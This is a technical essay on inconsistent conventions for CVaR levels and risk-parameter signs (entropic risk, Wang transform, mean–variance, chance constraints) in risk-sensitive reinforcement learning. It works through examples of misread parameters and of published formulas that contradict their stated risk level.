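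"One-tailed" means the remaining 2.5% lies entirely at one end of the distribution. A two-sided interval with 2.5% at each end would cover 95%, so a reader who overlooks the word could use the wrong tail mass. The term doesn't specify which end is the bad one, so Hardy's remark about banks matters here. A bank's worst days start at the 97.5th percentile of its losses. A program that stores profits needs the 2.5th percentile instead, because the 97.5th marks the start of the bank's best days. In Acerbi and Tasche's notation, the Basel level is $\alpha = 0.025$.

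The same level also means different things for different risk measures. For a normal distribution, expected shortfall at 97.5% lies 2.34 standard deviations beyond the mean, and VaR at 99% lies 2.33 beyond it. A bank that switches from 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall therefore reports a lower level but almost the same amount of risk. Someone who compares only the levels would conclude that the bank had become less cautious.

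### One definition of VaR, two of CVaR

Control theory and operations research usually minimise costs, and much of reinforcement learning maximises rewards. Chow and Ghavamzadeh follow the first habit and Rigter and colleagues the second. Yet both papers give exactly the same definition of VaR "at confidence level α":

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z \mid F(z) \ge \alpha\}$$

where $F(z)$ is the probability that $Z$ is at most $z$. They part ways only at CVaR. For a continuous distribution, Rigter and colleagues define it as $E[Z \mid Z \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)]$, and Chow and Ghavamzadeh as $E[Z \mid Z \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)]$. The direction of one inequality sign decides whether $\alpha = 0.05$ means the worst 5% or the worst 95%. A reader who checks only that the two papers agree on "confidence level" and on VaR will find that they do, and may combine formulas from both.

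Tail mass suits the method in Rigter and colleagues because it keeps the updates simple. They treat CVaR as a game between the planner and an adversary that makes bad events more likely. The adversary has a limited budget and can multiply the probability of a whole sequence of events by at most $1/\alpha$. The planner tracks the remaining budget in a variable $y$, which starts at $\alpha$ and is multiplied at each update by the factor the adversary used. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the adversary starts with a maximum factor of 20. If it makes a traffic jam five times as likely and the jam occurs, $y$ rises to 0.25, which leaves a factor of 4 for later events. If the level were written as 0.95 instead, every update would also need two subtractions.

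Rigter's *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses costs, so its CVaR averages the right tail, whereas the 2021 paper averages the left. Both choices are correct for their settings, but a programmer who moves code between them must switch tails, even though the author, the symbol and the value of $\alpha$ are the same.

### Costs with a small number

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how dangerous the worst runs of trained robot controllers are. They define $\alpha$ as the "upper-tail mass" of the cost of an episode:

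$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Each controller ran for 100 episodes, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is the average cost of its ten most costly episodes. As in Acerbi and Tasche's notation, the number matches the phrase "worst 10%". The notation also avoids the need to convert costs into rewards.

A paper's citations don't reliably show which convention it uses either. Tetteh and Fleming cite Rockafellar and Uryasev when they introduce CVaR, but they write the level for the worst 10% as 0.1, while Rockafellar and Uryasev write it as 0.9. Chow and Ghavamzadeh also cite Rockafellar and Uryasev, and they do use the 0.9 convention.

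This difference can change whether a controller passes a safety test. In Tetteh and Fleming's illustration, a controller has zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten, and the budget is 25. The average cost is 10, but the worst 10% of episodes average 100, so the controller fails their test for safety in the tail. If an evaluator enters the same 0.1 in a function that follows Chow and Ghavamzadeh, the function averages the worst 90% of episodes. That gives 1,000/90, or about 11, so the controller passes.

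One of their measured results would change in the same way. They tested controllers trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard method that limits the average cost, on a simulated task in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards. The average cost was 19, but the worst 10% of episodes averaged 139, more than five times the budget. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so the worst 90% of episodes average at most 19/0.9, or about 21. If the tail level were misread as the worst 90%, these controllers would appear to be comfortably within the budget.

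### Rewards with a high number

Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road while crashing as little as possible. Their agent maximises the CVaR of its return, and their procedure for computing CVaR cuts off the cumulative distribution at $1-\alpha$:

$$\hat C_i = \frac{\min(C_i,\, 1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha}$$

$C_i$ is the probability of a return in one of the lowest $i$ bins. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the cap keeps the lowest 10% of returns and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Keeping the worst 5% therefore requires $\alpha = 0.95$, although the definition in the paper's text reads as if $\alpha$ were the tail mass.

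Stachowicz and Levine probably chose this convention so that raising $\alpha$ makes the agent more cautious, starting from 0, where it ignores risk. In simulation, they found far fewer crashes and rollovers at about 0.9 than at 0, with slightly better driving performance. At 0.95 and above, performance dropped sharply. A reader who takes their $\alpha$ for a tail mass would wrongly conclude that the best results came from an almost risk-neutral agent, and that the car became slow when it took nearly every outcome into account.

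### Where recent papers fall

Two checks identify a paper's convention. Whether the optimiser maximises or minimises the quantity inside CVaR shows whether that quantity is a reward or a cost. The level $\alpha$ is the tail mass if CVaR equals the plain average at $\alpha = 1$, and one minus the tail mass if it does so at $\alpha = 0$. The range allowed for $\alpha$ sometimes shows which definition applies. Rigter and colleagues use $(0,1]$, which excludes 0 because their formula divides by $\alpha$. *RACER* uses $0 \le \alpha < 1$ because its formula divides by $1-\alpha$. Chow and Ghavamzadeh, like Tetteh and Fleming, exclude both ends, so their ranges don't show which definition they use.

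| | Level is the tail mass: worst 5% = 0.05 | Level is one minus the tail mass: worst 5% = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | Rigter and colleagues (2021); *Return Capping* (2025); *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025); Liu and colleagues (2026) | Stachowicz and Levine (2024) |
| **Cost** | Rigter's 2023 work; *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026); Tetteh and Fleming (2026) | Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014); He and colleagues (2026) |

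These papers are too few, and too far from a random sample, to show how common each convention is, but they do show that the field has not converged, because the 2026 papers alone fall in three of the four cells. The cost row is easier to misread for people working on constrained reinforcement learning today. He and colleagues trained their navigation robot at 0.9 to protect against the worst 10% of episodes, which Tetteh and Fleming write as 0.1, and both papers deal with robots that must keep a cost within a budget.

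Some papers do not fit in any one cell. For example, neighbouring formulas in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mix the two readings of the level. According to Tetteh and Fleming, the paper reports CVaR at 0.5 and 0.25. The 0.5 means the same under either reading, but the 0.25 could mean the worst quarter of episodes or the worst three quarters.

### "The worst 5%" in four notations

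Let $Q_R$ be the quantile function of a reward and $Q_L$ that of a cost. The table gives the level and formula for the worst 5% under each convention. Its last column shows the result of entering 0.05 regardless of convention when the data are the whole numbers from 1 to 20, all equally likely, with an average of 10.5.

| Convention | Level for the worst 5% | Formula | Result of entering 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
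| Reward, tail mass | 0.05 | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} Q_R(u)\,du$ | 1 |
| Reward, one minus tail mass | 0.95 | $\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_0^{1-\alpha} Q_R(u)\,du$ | 10 |
| Cost, tail mass | 0.05 | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q_L(u)\,du$ | 20 |
| Cost, one minus tail mass | 0.95 | $\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1} Q_L(u)\,du$ | 11 |

$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ can therefore have four different values on the same twenty numbers. Two are 10 and 11, each half a unit from the average. The other two are the lowest and highest numbers in the list, and which one is the worst outcome depends on whether the numbers are rewards or costs.

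Converting between rows that share a sign requires replacing $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$ everywhere in the formula and the configuration. Converting between a reward row and a cost row requires negating the data, averaging the other end of the distribution, and switching between maximising and minimising. The level stays the same if both rows use the tail mass or both use one minus the tail mass.

### Averaging the best outcomes on purpose

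The cost formulas in the table are still mathematically valid for rewards, but they average the best outcomes. For a reward $Z$ and a level of 0.95, Chow and Ghavamzadeh's expression $E[Z \mid Z \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)]$ is the average of the best 5% of outcomes. Some researchers want this average, as in the search for new algorithms mentioned in the previous section.

The level matters for these objectives too. A researcher who wants the average of the best 5% of rewards but enters 0.05 in that expression gets the average of the best 95%. For the numbers from 1 to 20, that is 11 instead of 20. The search then comes close to maximising the overall average and only weakly favours rare successes.

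## Risk parameters whose sign sets the attitude

A misread CVaR level removes most of a system's caution, but the system still doesn't seek risk. Several other risk parameters can be positive or negative, with zero as the neutral value, and the wrong sign turns a cautious system into a risk-seeking one. Papers differ on which sign means caution.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk replaces the plain average with an average of exponentials:

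$$\rho_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log E[\exp(\beta X)]$$

The result is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the optimiser treats as equal to the gamble $X$. The highest values of $X$ dominate the average when β is positive, and the lowest values dominate when β is negative.

If $X$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the exponentials has an exact formula, which QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, an online economics lecture, uses for a similar criterion:

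$$E[\exp(\beta X)] = \exp\left(\beta\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\sigma^2\right)$$

Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

$$\rho_\beta(X) = \mu + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

For other distributions this is an approximation, reliable only when β times the variance is small, so a wider spread requires a smaller β.

Suppose an optimiser can choose between a sure reward of 6 and a gamble whose reward is normally distributed with mean 7 and variance 100. At β = −0.1 the gamble is worth 7 − 5 = 2, so the optimiser refuses it. At β = +0.1 it is worth 7 + 5 = 12, so the optimiser takes it. A risk-neutral optimiser would also take it, valuing it at its mean of 7. If the mean were 3 instead, the risk-neutral optimiser would refuse the gamble, but the optimiser with β = +0.1 would value it at 8 and still take it.

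For costs the averse sign is positive, because the optimiser minimises and the spread should make the score higher. Written as costs, the gamble has a mean of −7 and the sure option is −6. At β = +0.1 the gamble scores −2, so the optimiser prefers the sure −6. At β = −0.1 it scores −12 and wins. In general,

$$\rho_\beta(-R) = -\rho_{-\beta}(R)$$

A programmer who converts rewards to costs must negate the data, switch from maximising to minimising, and flip the sign of β. A CVaR tail mass keeps its value in the same conversion, so someone used to CVaR could easily forget to flip the sign of β.

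The wrong sign can make a rare disaster almost irrelevant to an option's value. The option Crash pays 10 with probability 0.95 and −50 otherwise. Its entropic value is −20.5 at β = −0.1 and 9.49 at β = +0.1, compared with 6 for Safe. If the bad outcome were −5,000 instead of −50, the value at β = +0.1 would fall by only about 0.001. The variance formula gives −1.55 and 15.55 for the same two values of β. It gets the direction of the change right but not the size, and 15.55 is higher than Crash's best outcome.

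The effect of β also depends on the units of the reward. If a team multiplies every reward by 10 and leaves β at −0.1, the system becomes as cautious as it would have been with the original rewards and β = −1.

### Two signs in current use

Sign conventions for risk parameters have differed for decades. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximised the certainty equivalent of rewards from a sequence of decisions. A common form of this criterion is −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γR)], where a positive γ means risk aversion. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, minimised costs and measured risk aversion by −θ, so a cautious controller has a negative θ.

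*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a review of control methods, gives a criterion with Whittle's sign for a cost $Z$:

$$-\frac{2}{\theta}\log E\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\theta Z}{2}\right)\right] \approx E[Z] - \frac{\theta}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$$

Both the sign and the scale differ from the first formula. A cost setting of β = 0.1 corresponds to θ = −0.2.

Recent papers that maximise rewards differ on which sign of β is cautious. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) and *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), a negative β is cautious. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) instead uses −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], which makes a positive β cautious. Mortensen and Talebi note "a lack of consensus regarding the sign of β" and say they follow the actuarial literature. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for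 Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the warning, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses the same sign. Anyone who copies β = 0.1 from these three papers into the actor-critic formula will value the gamble at 12 instead of 2.

Slow learning would not reveal a sign error in β. Mortensen and Talebi prove upper and lower bounds on the number of samples an agent needs. Both bounds grow exponentially with the absolute value of β, so its sign does not affect them.

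Sign conventions can also change within a paper. Mortensen and Talebi's appendix defines an entropic risk measure as (1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] and states that it approaches the expected reward as β goes to zero. The correct limit is minus the expected reward, so a sure reward of 6 gives −6. The same appendix defines CVaR as the average of the lowest outcomes, with no change of sign. Better outcomes therefore lower the first measure and raise the second, although the appendix calls both risk measures. The formula in the main text, which the algorithm uses, is correct.

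Some versions leave out the factor 1/β. *CURIO* (2026), a method that trains a language model while it searches for solutions to an open problem, maximises log E[exp(βR)] and allows only positive β. This restriction is necessary because at β = −0.1 the expression equals −0.6 for Safe and 6 for Dud, whose reward is always −60, so the optimiser would choose Dud. When *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* drops the logarithm and 1/β, it multiplies by the sign of β to keep the ranking correct.

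The neutral value can change too. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) writes exponential utility as a base γ raised to the power of the reward. Values of γ below 1 are risk-averse, values above 1 are risk-seeking, and the risk-neutral limit is 1. Since γ equals exp(β), a base of 0.9 corresponds to β of about −0.105 and gives the gamble a value of 1.7. Entering 0.9 as β gives 52 instead.

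### Risk-seeking training of language models

Designers sometimes want a positive β for rewards. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, trained models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Ordinary training raised the chance that a single answer is correct, but often by making the answers more alike, which does little for pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. The researchers therefore maximised entropic risk with a positive β, which moves the objective from the average reward towards the maximum.

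The first test of the idea was a toy problem with 100 actions. The policy started near an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1.0. It stayed at 0.6 when β was below 4 and reached 1.0 when β was 4 or more. On six mathematics benchmarks with five language models, the method improved pass@k and matched or improved single-answer accuracy.

The training formula shows what a reversed sign would do. For each prompt the model writes $N$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the training reinforces answer $i$ in proportion to its advantage:

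$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}} - 1\right)$$

Take 16 answers, with a reward of 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The formula gives these advantages for the odd one out:

| Group of 16 answers | β near 0 | β = 4 | β = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only good answer | 0.94 | 2.89 | 0.25 |
| The only bad answer | −0.94 | −0.25 | −2.89 |

The sign of β determines whether training concentrates on rare successes (positive) or rare failures (negative). Suppose one answer in sixteen is harmful, and a team trying to eliminate such answers copies β = 4 from a mathematics project. The harmful answer then gets about a quarter of the correction it would get in ordinary training, and about a twelfth of what it would get with β = −4. The average reward may look fine throughout training, because the other fifteen answers are already good.

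The reason to seek risk is even clearer in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which trains a model on a single problem, such as writing a faster program for a computer chip, where only the best solution matters. By contrast, *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) adds a risk measure to fine-tuning on human preferences to better balance alignment against drift from the original model. Language-model developers now have published methods for both purposes, so an unexplained β in a configuration file doesn't show which one the team intended.

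### The Wang transform and other distortions

A distortion measure leaves the outcomes alone and changes their probabilities. The Wang transform, which comes from insurance pricing, does this by shifting a normal distribution. In the version in Wang (2002), in *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, the new cumulative probability is

$$F^*(x) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(F(x)) + \lambda\right)$$

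where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. A positive λ makes low outcomes more likely. For a normal distribution the mean becomes $\mu - \lambda\sigma$, so the gamble with mean 7 and standard deviation 10 is worth 2 at λ = 0.5 and 12 at λ = −0.5.

For a loss, Wang applies the formula either to $F$ with −λ or, equivalently, to $1-F$ with λ. The earlier *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (Wang, 1999) always applied the shift to $1-F$, which changes a normal mean to $\mu + \alpha\sigma$. Valuing an asset cautiously therefore required a negative α in 1999 and a positive λ in 2002.

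Distributional reinforcement learning, where the agent learns the whole distribution of returns, reversed the sign again. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that takes a number τ between 0 and 1 and returns the quantile of the return at that level. Averaging over random values of τ gives the mean. To change the attitude to risk, they first replace τ with

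$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \eta\right)$$

A negative η moves τ towards the low quantiles and makes the agent cautious. At η = −0.5 the gamble is worth 2.

*RiskQ* (2023), a method for teams of agents, uses the same expression, with α in place of η, to weight each quantile instead of choosing which quantile to sample. This is the inverse operation, so a positive α is cautious. With the parameter set to 0.5, the gamble is worth 2 in *RiskQ* and 12 in an implicit quantile network.

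Dabney and colleagues present both versions as if they were equal. Their sampling formula agrees with their statement that a negative η is risk-averse, but an integral a few lines later, which weights the quantiles, implies the opposite. They also write that concave distortions are risk-averse, although the Wang function is convex when η is negative. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) labels the sampling function as an inverse, which makes the relationship clearer, and still treats negative η as risk-averse.

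Dabney and colleagues also tested different distortions on six Atari games and scored each by average reward. The risk-seeking Wang setting of 1.5 did significantly worse than the neutral policy on three games. On the other three, a team that had reversed the sign by mistake might have seen nothing unusual in the scores.

CVaR fits the same scheme. For rewards, an implicit quantile network draws τ between 0 and η, so η = 1 is risk-neutral. For costs, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* draws τ between α and 1, so α = 0 is risk-neutral. Applying the reward version to costs would average the lowest costs instead of the highest.

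### Mean–variance weights

A mean–variance objective for rewards maximises the mean minus λ times the variance. With λ = 0.05, a gamble with mean 7 and variance 100 scores 7 − 5 = 2. If the programmer writes a plus sign instead of the minus sign, or enters λ as −0.05, it scores 12.

Negating the data does not change the variance, so a cost objective has to add the variance penalty instead of subtracting it. If a programmer converts rewards to costs and switches to minimising but still subtracts the penalty, the gamble scores −7 − 5 = −12. This is lower than the sure option's −6, so the system picks the gamble, making the objective risk-seeking.

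A different mistake is to use the standard deviation instead of the variance. The penalty at λ = 0.05 then drops from 5 to 0.5, and the optimiser takes the gamble, which now scores 6.5. The optimiser is still slightly risk-averse, so the effect resembles a CVaR level error more than a sign error.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits how often something bad may happen. If a violation is a reward below 0, the constraint is

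$$P(R < 0) \le \delta$$

With δ = 0.05, the gamble fails because its 24% chance of a negative reward exceeds the 5% limit, so the optimiser chooses the sure reward of 6. If someone misreads δ as the required probability of safety and enters 0.95, the gamble passes, and the optimiser chooses it for its higher average reward of 7.

The misread constraint excludes almost nothing. For a normal reward with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest mean that passes is 16.4 at level 0.05 but −16.4 at level 0.95. The optimiser still maximises the average, so in practice it becomes risk-neutral rather than risk-seeking.

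Reversing the inequality inside the probability is worse, because the system must then have negative rewards at least 95% of the time. People would probably notice that quickly.

Like VaR, even a correct chance constraint does not depend on the size of a violation, so Crash passes at δ = 0.05 whether its bad outcome is −50 or −5,000.

### Neutral values and averse directions

The table assumes that the optimiser maximises rewards and minimises costs.

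| Parameter | Neutral value | Averse for rewards | Averse for costs | Result of a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β in (1/β) log E[exp(βX)] | 0 (limit) | Negative | Positive | Wrong sign: seeks risk |
| β in −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] | 0 (limit) | Positive | Negative | Wrong sign: seeks risk |
| Base γ in exponential utility | 1 (limit) | Below 1 | Above 1 | Entered as β: 0.9 changes from averse to strongly seeking for rewards |
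| Wang shift of cumulative probabilities or quantile weights | 0 | Positive | Negative | Wrong sign: seeks risk |
| Wang shift of the sampled τ | 0 | Negative | Positive | Wrong sign: seeks risk |
| λ in mean − λ × variance | 0 | Positive | Negative | Wrong sign: seeks risk |
| Allowed violation probability δ | 1 (no constraint) | Lower | Lower | 0.05 read as 0.95: almost no protection |

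## Published formulas that contradict their stated risk level

A paper can define its risk level one way and then print a formula that uses it another way. A programmer who copies only the formula then gets more or less caution than the text describes. The cases below come from seven papers on reinforcement learning. They were found by searching for such errors, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is.

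A wrong published formula does not prove that the program was wrong, because an error can enter when authors write up working code. The published results sometimes show which version of a formula the program used, since two versions can predict different behaviour. The formulas here come from preprints, so anyone relying on one should also check the final publication, any correction notice and any released code. The calculations are independent checks that a reader can repeat with a normal distribution table.

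### A missing inverse

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained simulated cars to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. Their system predicts the mean $Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the return from each action, and models the return as normally distributed. The car then maximises CVaR, which they define as the average return up to the α-percentile. Their α is the tail mass, so α = 0.01 should make the car very cautious.

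In this notation, the earlier formula for the CVaR of a normal distribution reads

$$Q - \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution Φ. The paper instead prints

$$Q - \frac{\phi(\alpha)}{\Phi(\alpha)}\,\sigma$$

Let $z$ be the point on the standard normal curve where the tail ends. The tail mass is then $\Phi(z)$, and the correct penalty is $\phi(z)/\Phi(z)$ standard deviations. For a tail mass α, the point is $z = \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$. The printed formula uses α itself as $z$, so it gives a valid CVaR, but at tail mass $\Phi(\alpha)$ instead of α.

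Since α lies between 0 and 1, the point is at or to the right of the centre of the curve, so the tail always includes at least half of all outcomes. Tang and colleagues trained with α from 0.01 to 1, which under the printed formula gives only tails from the worst 50% to the worst 84% of outcomes.

| α | Correct penalty (standard deviations) | Printed penalty | Tail mass the printed penalty corresponds to |
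|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

At α = 0.01, the printed formula applies about 30% of the intended penalty. This is a much smaller mistake than a level error, which would leave about 1%, but it can still change decisions. For example, consider a choice between a sure reward of 6 and a gamble with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The gamble is worth −6.7 under the correct formula, which makes the sure reward the better choice, but the printed formula gives 12.1, which favors the gamble.

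The formula is also wrong at α = 1, where the objective should be the plain average but still includes a penalty of 0.29 standard deviations. When α is above about 0.78, the printed formula applies a larger penalty than the correct one.

### Why the results still look right

Both penalties shrink steadily as α rises, so under both formulas a lower α should make the car more careful. Tang and colleagues report this trend. In 100 left turns under training conditions, the car never collided at α = 0.02, 0.1 or 0.3, but it collided in 2% of trials at 0.6 and 15% at 1. It also took longer to finish at low α because it waited for wider gaps. An experiment that tests only whether caution increases as α falls cannot distinguish between the formulas.

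Some results give evidence about which formula was used, though none is conclusive. In the merging task with traffic 5 metres per second faster than in training, the car completed 5% of merges at α = 0.1 and 54% at α = 0.3. Between those settings, the penalty falls by 0.60 standard deviations under the correct formula but only 0.12 under the printed one, so the correct formula explains the jump more easily. But a small change in the penalty could also change the behaviour of a car close to a decision threshold.

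The results at α = 1 fit neither formula well. At that setting the car should be risk-neutral, or slightly cautious under the printed formula, but it collided in 15% of left turns under training conditions. A standard method that maximises the average return collided in none. Something other than the coefficient must have contributed, perhaps the difficulty of training one network for every α at once.

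In a small but more informative test in the appendix, a vehicle chooses between a fast lane and a slow lane over four steps. Each step's reward has mean 2 and variance 4 in the fast lane, and mean 1 and variance 1 in the slow lane. The total reward for all four steps has mean 8 and standard deviation 4 in the fast lane, and mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in the slow lane. With a penalty of $k$ standard deviations, the fast lane scores $8 - 4k$ and the slow lane $4 - 2k$, so the slow lane scores higher only if $k$ exceeds 2.

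The correct penalty exceeds 2 when α is below about 0.06. The printed penalty never exceeds 0.80, so a vehicle using it would choose the fast lane at every α. Tang and colleagues report that the slow lane is best when α is small, so they did not get this result from the printed formula. They evaluated each policy from 1,000 random trials, and probably averaged the worst ones directly. This argument assumes the 4 is a variance, as in the paper's notation elsewhere. If it is a standard deviation, the slow lane is best at small α under both formulas, and the reported result doesn't show which one they used.

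The lane test does not show what happened in the driving experiments, where the system had to compute CVaR at every training step and sampling would have been too slow. The paper links to code for the methods it compares against, but not to its own code.

### The formula in later papers

*Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Sjölund, 2023) uses the same coefficient for costs. It correctly defines CVaR as the average cost at or above the $1-\alpha$ quantile, so $\alpha$ is the tail mass. But its next formula adds $\phi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$ standard deviations to the average cost, citing Tang and colleagues without noting a problem.

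The task is to control the water level in the lower of two connected tanks while keeping the level in the upper one at or below 10 centimetres. The total cost must stay below −250, so a more negative cost leaves more margin. Training used α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, for which the correct penalties are 1.75 and 0.80 standard deviations. The printed formula gives 0.74 and 0.51.

The error matters more in a constraint than in a ranking, because the limit is a fixed number. Suppose a controller has an average cost of −270 with a standard deviation of 15. At α = 0.1 its correct CVaR is about −244, which exceeds the limit, but the printed formula gives about −259, so the controller passes. Zhang and Sjölund report that the controller trained at α = 0.1 kept further from the critical level, but that result would be expected under either formula.

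A different slip appears in Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *GIN*, a method for driving in city traffic that predicts how nearby cars will move. They print the penalty as

$$\frac{\phi(\Phi(\alpha))}{\alpha}$$

This is the correct formula without the "−1" that turns Φ into its inverse. They also cite Tang and colleagues as the source, but that paper gives a different formula. At α = 0.1 the penalty is 3.45 standard deviations instead of 1.75, and at α = 0.01 it is 35 instead of 2.67. For α between about 0.27 and 0.78, the formula is not cautious enough. At α = 0.5 it gives 0.63 instead of 0.80.

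This error makes a system far too cautious at the low tail masses that safety work normally uses, so a car would probably not move. Yoo and colleagues mention that worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), the method they build on, becomes overly pessimistic at conservative risk levels. The printed formula would cause this, but the correct one can too.

The paper does not report the α used in its experiments, so a reader cannot work out the penalty. Its training procedure calls WCSAC for its updates, and the program may have inherited a correct formula from WCSAC. The paper links to its code, which could show both the α and the formula used.

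*TRC* (2023), another method for limiting the CVaR of costs, gives the correct coefficient, $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))/\alpha$, but introduces CVaR as an average over the region where the cumulative distribution is above α. At α = 0.1, that region is the worst 90% of costs, while the equation directly below averages the worst 10%. The formulas are correct, so the common advice to trust the words over the symbols would fail here.

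### A maze that separates two readings

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents a method called ORAC, which encourages a cautious agent to explore more. Its equation 3 defines the CVaR of a cost with α as the tail mass:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = E\big[X \mid X \ge F_X^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big]$$

Equation 11, which describes how the agent estimates the same quantity, uses α as the confidence level:

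$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Z(k)\,dk$$

Here $Z(k)$ is the agent's estimate of the cost quantile at level $k$. Equations 5 and 16 agree with equation 11. An experiment in the paper distinguishes the two readings, because they lead to different routes through a maze.

The agent can reach its goal by a short path or a long one. The long path always has a cost of 4. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The agent cannot see in advance whether the guard is there. The guard appears with probability 0.15 in one version of the maze and 0.10 in the other. The agent loses one point of reward per step for the first 32 steps, so the short path earns more reward. The cost limit is 5 and α is 0.05.

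Under equation 3, the agent looks at the worst 5% of trips. The guard appears more often than that in both versions, so every trip in the tail costs 20 and the short path breaks the limit. Under equation 11, the agent averages the worst 95%. With a guard probability of 0.15 this is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 20 + 0.80 \times 2}{0.95} = 4.84$$

| Guard probability | Average cost of short path | Worst 5% (equation 3) | Worst 95% (equation 11) |
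|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.70 | 20 | 4.84 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 20 | 3.89 |

Equation 11 allows the short path in both versions, and an agent that followed it should take that path for the higher reward.

The reported behaviour fits equation 3. A risk-neutral agent settled on the short path in all ten training runs of each version. ORAC learned the long path in all ten runs with the likelier guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. WCSAC, with the same limit and α, learned it in six and three runs, respectively. The paper describes WCSAC's other runs as stuck, with the agent reaching the goal by neither route.

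The version with the rarer guard is the stronger evidence. When the guard probability is 0.15, equation 11 puts the short path only 0.16 below the limit, so an agent that slightly overestimated costs might reject that path by accident. When the probability is 0.10, the margin is 1.11.

The program therefore probably used the worst 5%, either because the code subtracts α from 1 or because somebody entered 0.95. The text supports this by explaining α = 0.05 as meeting the limit in 95% of episodes. A programmer who implements equation 11 and copies 0.05 from the experiment would get an agent that walks past the guard.

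The paper's other results show that "CVaR at 0.25" in its two simulated robot tasks means the average cost over the worst quarter of outcomes. For the risk-neutral agent in the first task, the average cost is 15.5, CVaR at 0.5 is 25.4 and CVaR at 0.25 is 31.0. If 0.25 meant the worst three quarters, its CVaR could not exceed the average over the worst half. Agents trained at 0.25 also had lower average costs than agents trained at 0.5 for both methods in both tasks, as expected if 0.25 is the stricter setting, although the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

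The appendix also contradicts itself on the multiplier for excess costs. One formula uses $1/\alpha$, but the text below it derives the multiplier from $1/(1-\alpha)$. The only worked example uses $\alpha = 0.5$, where both expressions equal 2, so the contradiction doesn't show. At $\alpha = 0.05$, they equal 20 and about 1.05.

### One paper, several confidence levels

Chow and colleagues define the CVaR of a cost with the multiplier $1/(1-\alpha)$, so α is the confidence level and α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of losses. In the next sentence, they say that CVaR equals the average of the "worst-case α-fraction of losses", which at α = 0.95 would be the worst 95%.

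The term "confidence level" shifts as well. In the CVaR constraint, it refers to α, and the cost limit is β. In the chance constraint a few lines later, the letters trade places:

$$P(\text{cost} \ge \alpha) \le \beta$$

Here α is the cost limit, and the paper calls β the confidence level although it is the allowed probability of a violation. A strict setting is therefore close to 1 in one constraint and close to 0 in the other. Later, when the paper derives an algorithm for the chance constraint, one equation uses β as the cost limit while the equations around it use α. Anyone who entered 0.05 for β in that equation would count every cost above 0.05 as a violation.

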